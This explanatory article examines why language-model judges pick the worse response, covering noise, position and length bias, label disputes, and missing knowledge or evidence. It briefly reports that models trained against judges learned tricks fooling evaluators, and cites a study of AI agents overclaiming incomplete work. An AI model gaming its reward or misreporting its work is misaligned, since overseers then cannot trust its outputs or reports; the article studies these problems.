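# Finding the causes of preference errors in language model judges

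## What a judge error is and what counts as its cause

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score a response or choose the better of two. Developers turned to LLM judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because an open request ("write a travel post about Hawaii") has no answer key that a simpler program could check against. The judge's final score or choice, called its verdict, is used in place of a person's opinion. Judges often choose the worse response, and different faults can lead to the same wrong choice.

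Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described the basic set-ups in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise judging, the model reads a question with two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer judging, it reads one response and scores it. Either method can include a reference solution. Pairwise judging becomes impractical with many systems because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

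A reward model does a similar job by giving each response a separate score. Developers train it on preference data (records of which of two responses someone preferred), and the response with the higher score counts as the preferred one. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, uses this rule to evaluate reward models alongside LLM judges that write. Most reward models write nothing, so they leave no reasoning to inspect, though some are designed to produce reasons.

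Judge errors matter for benchmarks because model rankings now depend partly on judges' verdicts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks language models, describes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* a test of office work in which judges compare submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It divides the comparisons among three judges from different companies to reduce bias toward a judge's own model family. Random errors mostly average out over many comparisons, but neither the number of comparisons nor the panel corrects for a preference that all three judges share.

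Judge errors matter for training because developers also use verdicts to shape new models. An LLM's preferences can serve as labels for training a reward model, or as the reward itself, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. The new model then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this in a controlled setting where a larger model's scores were correct by definition. Models trained against judges without a reasoning step received rising scores from those judges while their scores from the larger model began to fall. This did not happen with judges that reasoned first, though the models trained on them learned tricks that fooled the larger model too.

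### Errors and biases

A judge error is a verdict that contradicts the gold label, which is the preference that evaluators treat as correct. The gold label comes either from human raters or from an answer that someone can check, such as the result of a calculation. The term "judge error" does not imply any particular cause.

A judge bias is a systematic shift in verdicts caused by a property that should not affect them. That property is often a surface feature, meaning one of form rather than substance, such as length, headings, lists or tone. It can also be something outside the responses, such as the order in which they appear or a line in the prompt claiming that most people prefer one of them. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*.

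An invented example shows how error and bias differ. A user asks how many days February had in 1900. Response A gives 28 and explains that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Response B gives 29 because 1900 is divisible by 4. The gold label is A.

A judge with a strong bias toward bulleted lists will pick A from this pair if A has the bullets, and it will be right. If the bullets move to B and the wording stays the same, the judge will pick B and be wrong. The bias is present in both cases but causes an error only in the second. Another judge might have no formatting bias but misunderstand the leap-year rule, in which case it will wrongly pick B wherever the bullets are.

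Zhou and colleagues put the same distinction into symbols. Ideally a verdict depends only on how well each response does the task, so that $J = f(Q_A, Q_B)$, where $Q$ is the quality of a response under the instruction. In practice it is closer to

$$J = f(Q_A, Q_B, Z_A, Z_B, C),$$

where $Z$ covers the irrelevant properties of each response and $C$ the surrounding context. A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when $Z$ or $C$ changes and the two qualities stay fixed. The judge that has the leap-year rule wrong fails in a different place: it misjudges $Q$ itself. Zhou and colleagues reserve the phrase "judgment error" for failures of that sort. In the broader and more usual sense, a wrong verdict that comes from bias is an error as well.

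Someone has to decide what the judge should reward before calling a preference a bias, because the formula does not determine which properties belong in $Q$ and which in $Z$. For example, bullets are irrelevant in an answer to a question about February, but they matter if the user asked for a list.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to bias. The judge that favors lists will score very well on a test set whose better responses mostly have bullets. Zhou and colleagues found two reward models with almost identical accuracy on unaltered pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%. When they added irrelevant cues, one model lost 23.3% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 11.4%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly concludes that an LLM judge's agreement with human preferences can hide that judge's peculiarities.

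### How length became the standard explanation

Zheng and colleagues defined "verbosity bias" as a judge's preference for longer responses even when they are less clear or less accurate than shorter ones. To test for it, they took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two.

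The explanation became widely accepted through AlpacaEval, an automated ranking in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. Its builders did not control for length because human raters also tended to prefer longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was easy to exploit, since the same model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The paper then used a regression to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both responses had been equally long. This correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which relies on votes from human users, from 0.94 to 0.98.

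Response length is one of the best-supported explanations of judge error. It is easy to measure, its effect was large, and correcting for it brought the ranking closer to human votes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models also favor longer responses. Some evaluators now routinely correct for length. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports length-adjusted scores for its health benchmarks.

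But a length check tests only one property. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five judges on pairs where one response was a padded version of the other, and on pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and bullets). Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter response and strongly toward the markdown, so a length check would have missed its preference for markdown. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models strayed further from human preferences on vagueness and jargon than on length.

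A judge with little length bias may still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, below 0.011 for every judge. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly identical correlations, 0.0031 and 0.0032. But on the JudgeBench pairs, where the gold label rests on objective correctness, GPT-4o agreed with the label 67% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time.

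Even the statement that a judge "passes a length check" is incomplete without the name of the check, because the result can depend on which check was used. Norman and colleagues correlated length with verdicts on ordinary pairs of responses, and Llama 3.3 70B looked indifferent to length. In Soumik's test of 50 padded pairs, the same model showed the strongest preference for length of all five judges.

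### Four claims about a cause

If someone says that the judge in the February example chose wrongly because of the bullets, they could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. *Bullets predict the verdict.* This takes verdicts on many pairs, and a pattern that also holds on pairs that played no part in finding it.
2. *Changing the bullets changes the verdict.* This takes a controlled edit, a change to one property of the judge's input that is meant to leave everything else as it was, with verdicts from before and after.
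3. *The judge cites the bullets.* This takes only the judge's own text: its reasoning trace, which it writes before the verdict, or its rationale, the justification it gives with or after the verdict.
4. *The bullets explain this particular error.* This takes grounds for thinking that the same judge, on the same pair, would have chosen correctly without them.

Statisticians have long had to distinguish most of these. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the differences with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Forecasting whether a woman who takes the drug will develop diabetes is a different problem from advising her whether to take it, because the advice depends on what effect the drug would have. Deciding whether the drug caused the diabetes a woman already has is harder than either.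 The court, which ruled against the plaintiffs, asked separately whether Lipitor can cause diabetes and whether it had done so in the two women whose cases the court examined.

What separates prediction from the effect of a change is usually a confounder, a third property that moves with both the suspected cause and the verdict and so can create a false link between them. A doctor who gives one drug mainly to sicker patients will make that drug look harmful. For judges the obvious candidate is information. More informative answers are usually longer, as *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out, so a judge that rewards information will appear to reward length. Removing a hundred words of padding would then leave its verdicts alone, and removing a hundred words of fact would not. (Some of the literature uses the word more loosely. Dubois and colleagues call the preference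 for length itself a confounder.)

Predicting a judge's errors can be useful even when their cause is unknown. If long responses win suspiciously often, an evaluator can send those verdicts to a human for review without learning why they went wrong. But anyone who wants to repair the judge, or rewrite the responses it sees, needs to know what effect the change would have.

A judge's trace or rationale is faithful if it reports what caused the verdict, but it is not guaranteed to do so. A judge can write about accuracy when the response's bullet points decided the verdict. The verdict can even contradict the written reasoning openly, as in some of the judge errors that *RUMBA* (2026), a paper on a Russian-language benchmark, sorted by hand. In those cases the reasoning was mostly plausible.

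Claims about the cause of a particular error are the ones people most often make without evidence. A cause that has an effect across a population may have no effect on a given member of it. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) gives the example of diet, which may raise blood pressure in general but have had no effect on one patient. In an invented example for a judge, the worse response in each of 100 pairs has bullets, and the judge gets 30 pairs wrong. With the bullets removed, it gets 20 wrong. The bullets clearly increase errors, but how many of the original 30 did they cause?

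The judge makes 20 errors after the edit, so at most 20 of the original 30 survived it, and bullets caused at least ten. Bullets could have caused all 30 if the 20 errors after the edit are on pairs the judge previously got right. Based on the totals alone, the probability that bullets caused any given original error is between one third and one. Dawid and Musio also express this ambiguity as an interval for the "probability of causation", and they argue that more data of the same kind generally won't narrow it to a single value.

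A court can't observe how a patient would have fared over the same three years without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a language model judge on the same pair without the bullets. Recording the results for each pair, rather than as two totals, shows which errors went away. The comparison works only if the verdict is stable when nothing changes, which repeat and order tests must establish first, and if the edit removed only the bullets.

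Changing one thing at a time can also mislead when an error has two causes. For example, a judge might strongly favor bullets and also have the leap-year rule wrong. Suppose response B has bullets and treats 1900 as a leap year. If the bullets are removed, the judge still picks B because it counts 1900 as a leap year. If the bullets stay and the judge is given the correct rule, it still picks B because of the bullets. Neither change alone alters the verdict, so both causes would be wrongly ruled out.

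## Separating noise, answer order and disputed labels from real errors

A judge may change its verdict after someone removes the bullets from a response even if the bullets had no effect. Some verdicts vary from one run to the next, and some depend on which response comes first. Others count as errors only because the gold label is wrong. An evaluator who looks for a bias before setting these cases aside may mistake noise for bias.

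### Repeating the same judgment

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory it gives the same verdict every time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The flip rate of a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

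$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N},$$

where the $n$ terms count each verdict and $N$ is the number of trials. The average was 13.6% at temperature 1, but few pairs were close to it. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while over a quarter of the pairs had flip rates above 20%. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. They did not reach zero, probably because of rounding and the way the provider's servers process requests in batches. These figures may overstate ordinary noise. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some flips could be order effects.

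A newer judge was more consistent on a different task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify how AI agents had reported 774 pieces of incomplete work. When the judge classified identical input eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report made an explicit false claim or was only misleading. Picking one of the eight verdicts at random for each case changed the headline rates by less than one percentage point. A benchmark's totals can therefore be stable even when some individual verdicts are not, but a search for the causes of errors has to use the individual verdicts.

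The number of repeats needed depends on the pair. Yagubyan used the majority verdict from 50 trials as the reference and found that a single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. Matching it 95% of the time took 11 trials on average, but for pairs with flip rates of 10% or more, even 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%. An evaluator looking for a bias can set the unstable pairs aside instead of settling them, and a few repeats will reveal most of them.

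Single-answer scores need repeating too. In the same study, 44.7% of the variation in scores came from judges scoring the same response differently on different occasions. A single score on the ten-point scale had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so an 8 for one response and a 9 for another is weak evidence that the judge prefers the second.

### Swapping the answer order

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because of its place in the prompt. A judge with this bias can still give the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, so an evaluator tests for the bias by showing the judge the same two responses in both orders. If the judge picks whichever response comes first, it is choosing by position instead of consistently preferring one response.

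Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 15 judges, with over 150,000 judgments, in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (not the Soumik paper, which has the same main title). They used three measures:

- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated verdicts that match the most common one, averaged over pairs. It equals one minus the average flip rate.
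- *Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge reaches the same result in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, when the first response always wins, to 1, when the second always wins.

The published formula for preference fairness is long, but for pairs it simplifies to

$$PF = \frac{r - p}{n},$$

where $p$ is the number of pairs on which the judge favored the first position, $r$ the number on which it favored the second, and $n$ the number of all pairs. GPT-4o, for example, had a position consistency of 0.76 and a preference fairness of −0.12 on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Order therefore changed its verdict on 24% of pairs. It leaned toward the first response on about 18% and toward the second on about 6%.

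GPT-4o's repetition stability on the same questions was 1.00 after rounding, so its order effects were not noise. Most of the other capable judges scored above 0.9. But each judge made only three attempts per pair, and a judge that tossed a fair coin to choose between the two options would average 0.75, so these scores are less impressive than they look.

The direction of the bias also varied with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost balanced on MT-Bench (0.01) but leaned toward the second response on software development tasks (0.22). An evaluator therefore can't assume that position bias measured on one kind of task will hold for another.

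Norman and colleagues found the same combination of stability and bias in some newer models. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, yet the win rate of the first response was 19 percentage points away from an even split. For Claude Opus 4.6 the distance was only 0.4 points. A judge with a small distance can still be biased by order, because favoring the first response on some pairs and the second on equally many others cancels out in the average. Counting the pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses are swapped avoids this problem. By that count, Llama 3.3 70B was order-dependent on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

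Order seems to matter most when the responses are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose strongly with the quality gap, but part of this result follows from how they measured the gap. They inferred it from the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and counted each order-dependent pair as half a win. If every verdict depended on order, the measured gap would be zero, however different the responses were.

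Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, where they varied the gap directly. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in the hard set, all six came from one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 14.3% and 43.6%. The judges saw each order only once, so these rates include some random flips.

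Length, by contrast, had little to do with position bias. Shi and colleagues tested the length of the question, the responses and the whole prompt. Only average response length helped predict which position a judge favored, and only very slightly.

### Checking verdicts against one another

Preferences should also be transitive. A judge that prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. If it doesn't, and quality forms a single ranking, we know without a gold label that at least one of the three verdicts is wrong.

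Feng and colleagues turned the idea into a score. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ when $i$ comes first, −1 if it prefers $j$, and 0 for a tie. A pair is inconsistent when $y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}$, and the share of inconsistent pairs is called intra-pair instability. A second measure, weak total order violation, compares all the verdicts on a question with every possible ranking $O$ of the answers, ties allowed:

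$$TOV = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}],$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the verdict that ranking $O$ implies. The result is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the whole set to make sense, so the judge must have made at least that many errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.08 on the hard set, out of 30 verdicts per question. Most of that score comes from pairs where the verdict depended on answer order. No ranking can match both verdicts on such a pair, so each one forces at least one change. With 15 pairs per question and 25.0% of them inconsistent, these pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08. The transitivity test therefore revealed few problems with this judge beyond those already found by swapping the order.

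Ties complicate transitivity further. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in 15.2% of sets of five responses judged by Llama 3.1 70B. Most had the form "X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, but X beats Z". A sensible judge that treats small differences as ties could produce this pattern, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. Wang and colleagues had also recorded a tie when the verdict changed with answer order. When they instead added up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across both orders and chose the outcome with the largest total, the share of sets with contradictions fell to 4.4%.

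The same judge can also contradict itself between formats, by giving one response the higher score but choosing the other when comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found conflicts between scores and choices on 23.3% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and 28.0% for GPT-4o. They also counted a conflict when the judge gave two responses equal scores and then chose one of them. Such ties happen easily on a five-point scale. Suppose a judge gives one response a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both will most likely receive a 4, although their averages are 4.1 and 4.4. Using a 100-point scale and averaging over the probabilities cut the conflicts for Llama 3.1 70B to 14.9%. An evaluator should therefore diagnose errors in the format that the judge will actually use, because some errors may appear in only one format.

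Feng and colleagues tested whether explaining first makes a judge more consistent by asking 13 judges for the verdict alone. On easy pairs, ten of the 13 became less consistent. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 41.3% to 64.9% for Qwen3-30B and fell from 46.7% to 34.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Feng and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better without reasoning, but GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker judges, also improved. Having the judge write a rubric once per question and apply it to every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1%, which suggests that unclear criteria cause some of it.

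Passing all these tests doesn't make a verdict right. The judge that treats 1900 as a leap year will pick the wrong response every time, in either order. A judge that ranked responses purely by length would be perfectly transitive. Consistency is still useful for choosing a judge. Across the 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found that the more consistent ones made fewer errors, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between order violations and error rates on a labeled benchmark.

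### Relabeling the apparent errors

When a judge gives the same verdict every time and the gold label disagrees, the label may be wrong. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between human raters on MT-Bench of only 63% with ties included and 81% without them. They also had 20 graduate-level raters compare answers to 50 of the paper's own questions. The raters gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full sets. Different people saw the two answer orders, so the human figures include differences of opinion as well as carelessness and position bias.

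New raters should label the disputed pairs without knowing the original label or the judge's verdict, and they should see the responses in random order. Several raters per pair are better than one, since a single new label only replaces one noisy label with another.

Relabeling only the pairs where the judge disagreed with the label would overstate the judge's accuracy. Each changed label would remove one of the judge's counted errors, while wrong labels that the judge happened to match would go undetected. A fair check also includes relabeling a random sample of the pairs where the judge and the label agreed.

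Agreement between raters only measures how noisy the labels are. If two raters disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they agree, they may share a mistake. For example, three raters who all believe that 1900 was a leap year will unanimously confirm a wrong label. When the answer can be checked, as with a date or a calculation, someone should check it instead of taking a vote. For a question of taste, there may be no correct label, in which case the comparison should be recorded as a tie.

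### An example with 1,000 pairs

In a hypothetical example, a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers once each and disagrees with the gold label on 240. An evaluator repeats those 240 judgments, swaps the order of the answers, and then sends the remaining pairs to three new raters.

| Check | Pairs removed | Disagreements left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original comparison | – | 240 |
| Verdict changes on repetition | 20 | 220 |
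| Verdict changes with the order | 70 | 150 |
| New raters side with the judge | 40 | 110 |
| New raters call it a tie or cannot agree | 20 | 90 |

The checks leave 90 stable errors to explain, or 37.5% of the original 240 disagreements. If one bias caused all 90 and none of the rest, an evaluator who looked at all 240 would find it in just over a third of them. Changing the order of the checks would change how many pairs each one removes, because close pairs tend to fail several checks, but the same 90 would remain.

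The 760 agreements need checking too. If the verdict changes with the answer order on 100 of them, the judge was right on those partly by luck. If the new raters then relabel a random 100 of the other 660 and overturn five labels, that suggests the original comparison counted about 33 more stable errors as successes.

The 70 order-dependent disagreements also need further analysis, because position bias may be hiding another bias. For example, a judge might in effect give a response three points for coming second, two for having bullets and one for being correct. Suppose the wrong response has bullets and the correct one does not. The wrong response wins by five points to one when it comes second, and loses by four to two when it comes first. The judge picks the second response both times, so the pair looks like a simple case of position bias, even though the judge also gives bullets more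 weight than correctness.

Evaluators often handle order effects by averaging the judge's scores over both orders. In this example, the position points cancel and the wrong response wins by two to one because of its bullets, so a judge that was right half the time is now wrong every time. Averaging has removed the position bias and exposed the formatting bias. Accuracy has also fallen after order averaging on LLMBar, a test set that includes attractive wrong answers. An evaluator who discards all 70 pairs as position errors would miss the formatting bias.

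## Errors from missing knowledge, missing evidence or unclear criteria

A stable error can look like bias when the judge couldn't tell which response was right. For example, a judge that counts 1900 as a leap year may prefer a response with the wrong answer, and if that response is also longer, an evaluator may blame its length. Missing knowledge and length bias can both contribute to the error, because a judge that can't check an answer may rely on superficial features such as length. The length bias would then appear only on questions the judge can't solve, and shortening the responses wouldn't make it any better at judging them.

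An evaluator can test whether an error comes from missing knowledge, missing evidence or unclear criteria by supplying what the judge might lack and seeing whether the error goes away. Depending on the task, that could be the right answer, a source document or a clear statement of what makes one response better. The simplest test is to ask the judge to do the task itself, without supplying anything.

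### Having the judge solve the task

*JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs in which one response is right and the other is wrong. Of these, 154 test general knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming. To build the pairs, *JudgeBench* collected several GPT-4o answers to each of a set of hard questions and kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers. Both responses in a pair therefore come from the same model and tend to share a style, so the judge has few surface features to tell them apart by. GPT-4o-mini also checked that the "wrong" responses were not right answers in an unexpected format.

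Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The paper treats 50% as random guessing, but a judge that tossed a coin each time would score only 25% under this rule. GPT-4o's score of 56.6% is therefore further above chance than the 50% baseline suggests, though still poor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 70.6% on its low reasoning setting and 80.9% on its high one.

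Newer models do much better, as Norman and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. Their scores aren't directly comparable with these, though, because GPT-4o also did better in their test. Small judges still score poorly. *VERA* (2026), which describes a way to update judges periodically, reports 57.2% for a judge with 8 billion parameters and 62.1% for one with 14 billion.

The builders of JudgeBench also asked four models to answer the questions directly, without seeing any responses.

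| Model | Solving, all (%) | Judging, all (%) | Solving, coding (%) | Judging, coding (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The overall scores for solving and judging are close, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that judges fail on questions they can't answer. A model could solve 55% of the questions and judge 55% of the pairs correctly with only a modest overlap between the questions it solves and those it judges correctly. An evaluator needs to compare the results question by question to diagnose particular errors.

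The judge should answer each question several times without seeing the responses. If it keeps giving the same answer as the response it wrongly preferred, it probably has a fact or a rule wrong. If its answers vary, it was probably guessing. If it reliably answers correctly but still prefers the wrong response, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause and bias is more plausible. Coding is an exception, because a model can write a working program and still miss a bug in someone else's. All four models in the table were better at solving coding problems than at judging solutions to them.

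Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped from 64.3% to 44.8% when the pairs consisted of its own right and wrong answers. The other judges also scored lower on those pairs, but their scores fell by much less. A model that gets a question wrong half the time seems to have trouble recognizing which of its answers are wrong. When a pair mixes answers from two models, someone evaluating the judge may mistake this weakness for self-preference.

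### Do judges follow the stronger model?

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models judge mathematical answers. Each judge read two solutions and decided whether both, neither, only the first or only the second was right. When only one was right and it came from the model that did better on the dataset overall, judges were usually accurate, with Llama 3.1 70B sometimes approaching 100%. When the only right solution came from the weaker model, accuracy was often below 20%. The gap between the two models' overall scores explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy.

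Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges are biased toward stronger models, probably because those models write more convincingly. As evidence, they trained simple classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, and the classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. However, right and wrong solutions also differ in wording, as do solutions to easy and hard problems, so a classifier might predict many of the verdicts even if the judge only checked the mathematics.

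A shared mistake could produce the same pattern. Suppose a strong model and the judge both misunderstand the leap-year rule, while a weaker model correctly says that February 1900 had 28 days. The judge will choose the stronger model's answer, whatever its style, because it matches the judge's own. Questions that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong are likely to include many that the judge also gets wrong. The low accuracy also doesn't mean that the judge always chose the stronger model, since it could have accepted or rejected both solutions.

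Judges often fail when only the weaker model is right, but the study doesn't establish that the stronger model's style is the reason. Having the judge solve each problem first would help to separate the explanations. If the judge solves a problem correctly but then prefers the stronger model's wrong answer, the evidence for an effect of style is much stronger. Rewriting the weaker model's correct solution in the stronger model's style would test that effect directly.

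When the judge solved the problem itself, taking the majority answer from its solution and the two candidates was at least as accurate, on average, as letting it choose between the candidates.

### Supplying a reference answer

If a judge chooses wrongly because it doesn't know the answer, giving it the answer should help. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on questions with a single correct answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers the judge flags and the share of right answers it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 with no help and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the gain comes from the judge only having to notice a match, since a correct answer usually repeats the reference.

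The test can fail if the judge doesn't accept the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they received. For each question they wrote one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. A judge following instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference in front of it and reject the other. The measure of failure is the drop in accuracy after the swap:

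$$\text{gap} = ACC^{o} - ACC^{s},$$

where $ACC^{o}$ is accuracy with the original references and $ACC^{s}$ is accuracy with the swapped ones.

On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference answers were swapped for randomly chosen false ones. GPT-4o seems to have used the reference but also required the answer to be true, so it rejected both candidates. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. One that ignored the reference and graded from its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would always accept the candidate that contradicts the new reference and reject the one that matches it. Lee and colleagues found the largest drops where the candidate matched the false reference, which fits this explanation better than guessing.

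GPT-5 was barely affected, falling from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 13.8. Prompting was less reliable. A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the gap to 66.2. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the gap when the replacements were plausible wrong answers instead of random ones.

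Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between the reference and what the judge learned in training. They tested this on questions that a judge had answered wrongly, using the judge's own wrong answer as the replacement reference. The gap almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the grading procedure. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, as we'd expect if judges follow references less when they contradict well-established knowledge.

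In the experiment with the judge's own answers, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, but the judge graded about as accurately with it as with a reference that matched its answer. Correct references may therefore work in many cases where the judge is wrong, perhaps because its confidence is often low in those cases. They are less certain to work when the judge makes a mistake with high confidence, as with the leap-year rule. An evaluator can include a candidate that copies the reference word for word. If the judge rejects the copy, it isn't using the reference as intended, and the test can't rule out missing knowledge.

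A reference can also cause errors when many different answers would be acceptable. Kumar and colleagues had a judge look for false sentences in news summaries. With the original article, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When they added a good human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70% of them. The judge probably treated anything missing from the human summary as unsupported, even if the article contained it. For open-ended tasks like this, an evaluator should supply the source instead of a reference.

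### Supplying the source

A judge can't detect some errors from the response alone. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and answers that they don't contain enough information. A judge that sees only the answer finds no error in three attempts. When it is also given the passages, it identifies one that contains a price range per square foot.

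The main experiment used 400 answers in which human annotators had marked 562 errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors in each answer with and without the source passages. It found 366 of the marked errors without the passages and 514 with them. With the passages, it found 173 errors that it had missed without them, but missed 25 that it had found.

This result depends on how Kumar and colleagues decided whether a complaint matched a marked error. For the figures above, a small language model decided whether the complaint identified the error. Another method, meant to be stricter, checked whether the text quoted by the judge overlapped with the marked text. With this method, the judge found 95% of the errors without the source and 92% with it, a difference that could be chance. But the method could count an error as found when the judge quoted a large part of the answer, even if its complaint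 was about something else. Nobody checked the matching by hand, although a second language model agreed with over 90% of the decisions in a sample.

Better evidence comes from a test that needed no matching, in which judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims was supported by a document. Without the document, the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 was between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, the range was 0.775 to 0.795. Providing the document improved accuracy far more than switching judges did, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Replacing a judge with a stronger model would probably do little to fix errors caused by missing evidence.

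Missing evidence can also make a judge look harsh. On the news summaries, the judge without the article found 93% of the false sentences, but it also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the false ones. An evaluator who saw only the verdicts made without the article might have concluded that the judge was biased toward criticism.

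This test needs a control, because any extra document may change how a judge behaves. When Kumar and colleagues attached a source belonging to a different answer, the judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61%, but its false alarms also rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The judge was flagging more errors overall, and some of them happened to be real. With the right source, it found 92% of the marked errors and made 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. A useful source should improve both figures, or at least one without making the other much worse.

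If giving the judge the source doesn't help, the judge may have failed to find the relevant passage. Kumar and colleagues found that providing the source for long documents raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. An evaluator can then try supplying just the relevant sentences. In another of their tests, the judge saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, and found 98% as many errors as with the full source.

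### Showing the candidate's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator might show it to the judge as additional evidence. Unlike a reference or a source, this reasoning comes from the model under evaluation. It may reveal a mistake or make a wrong answer more persuasive.

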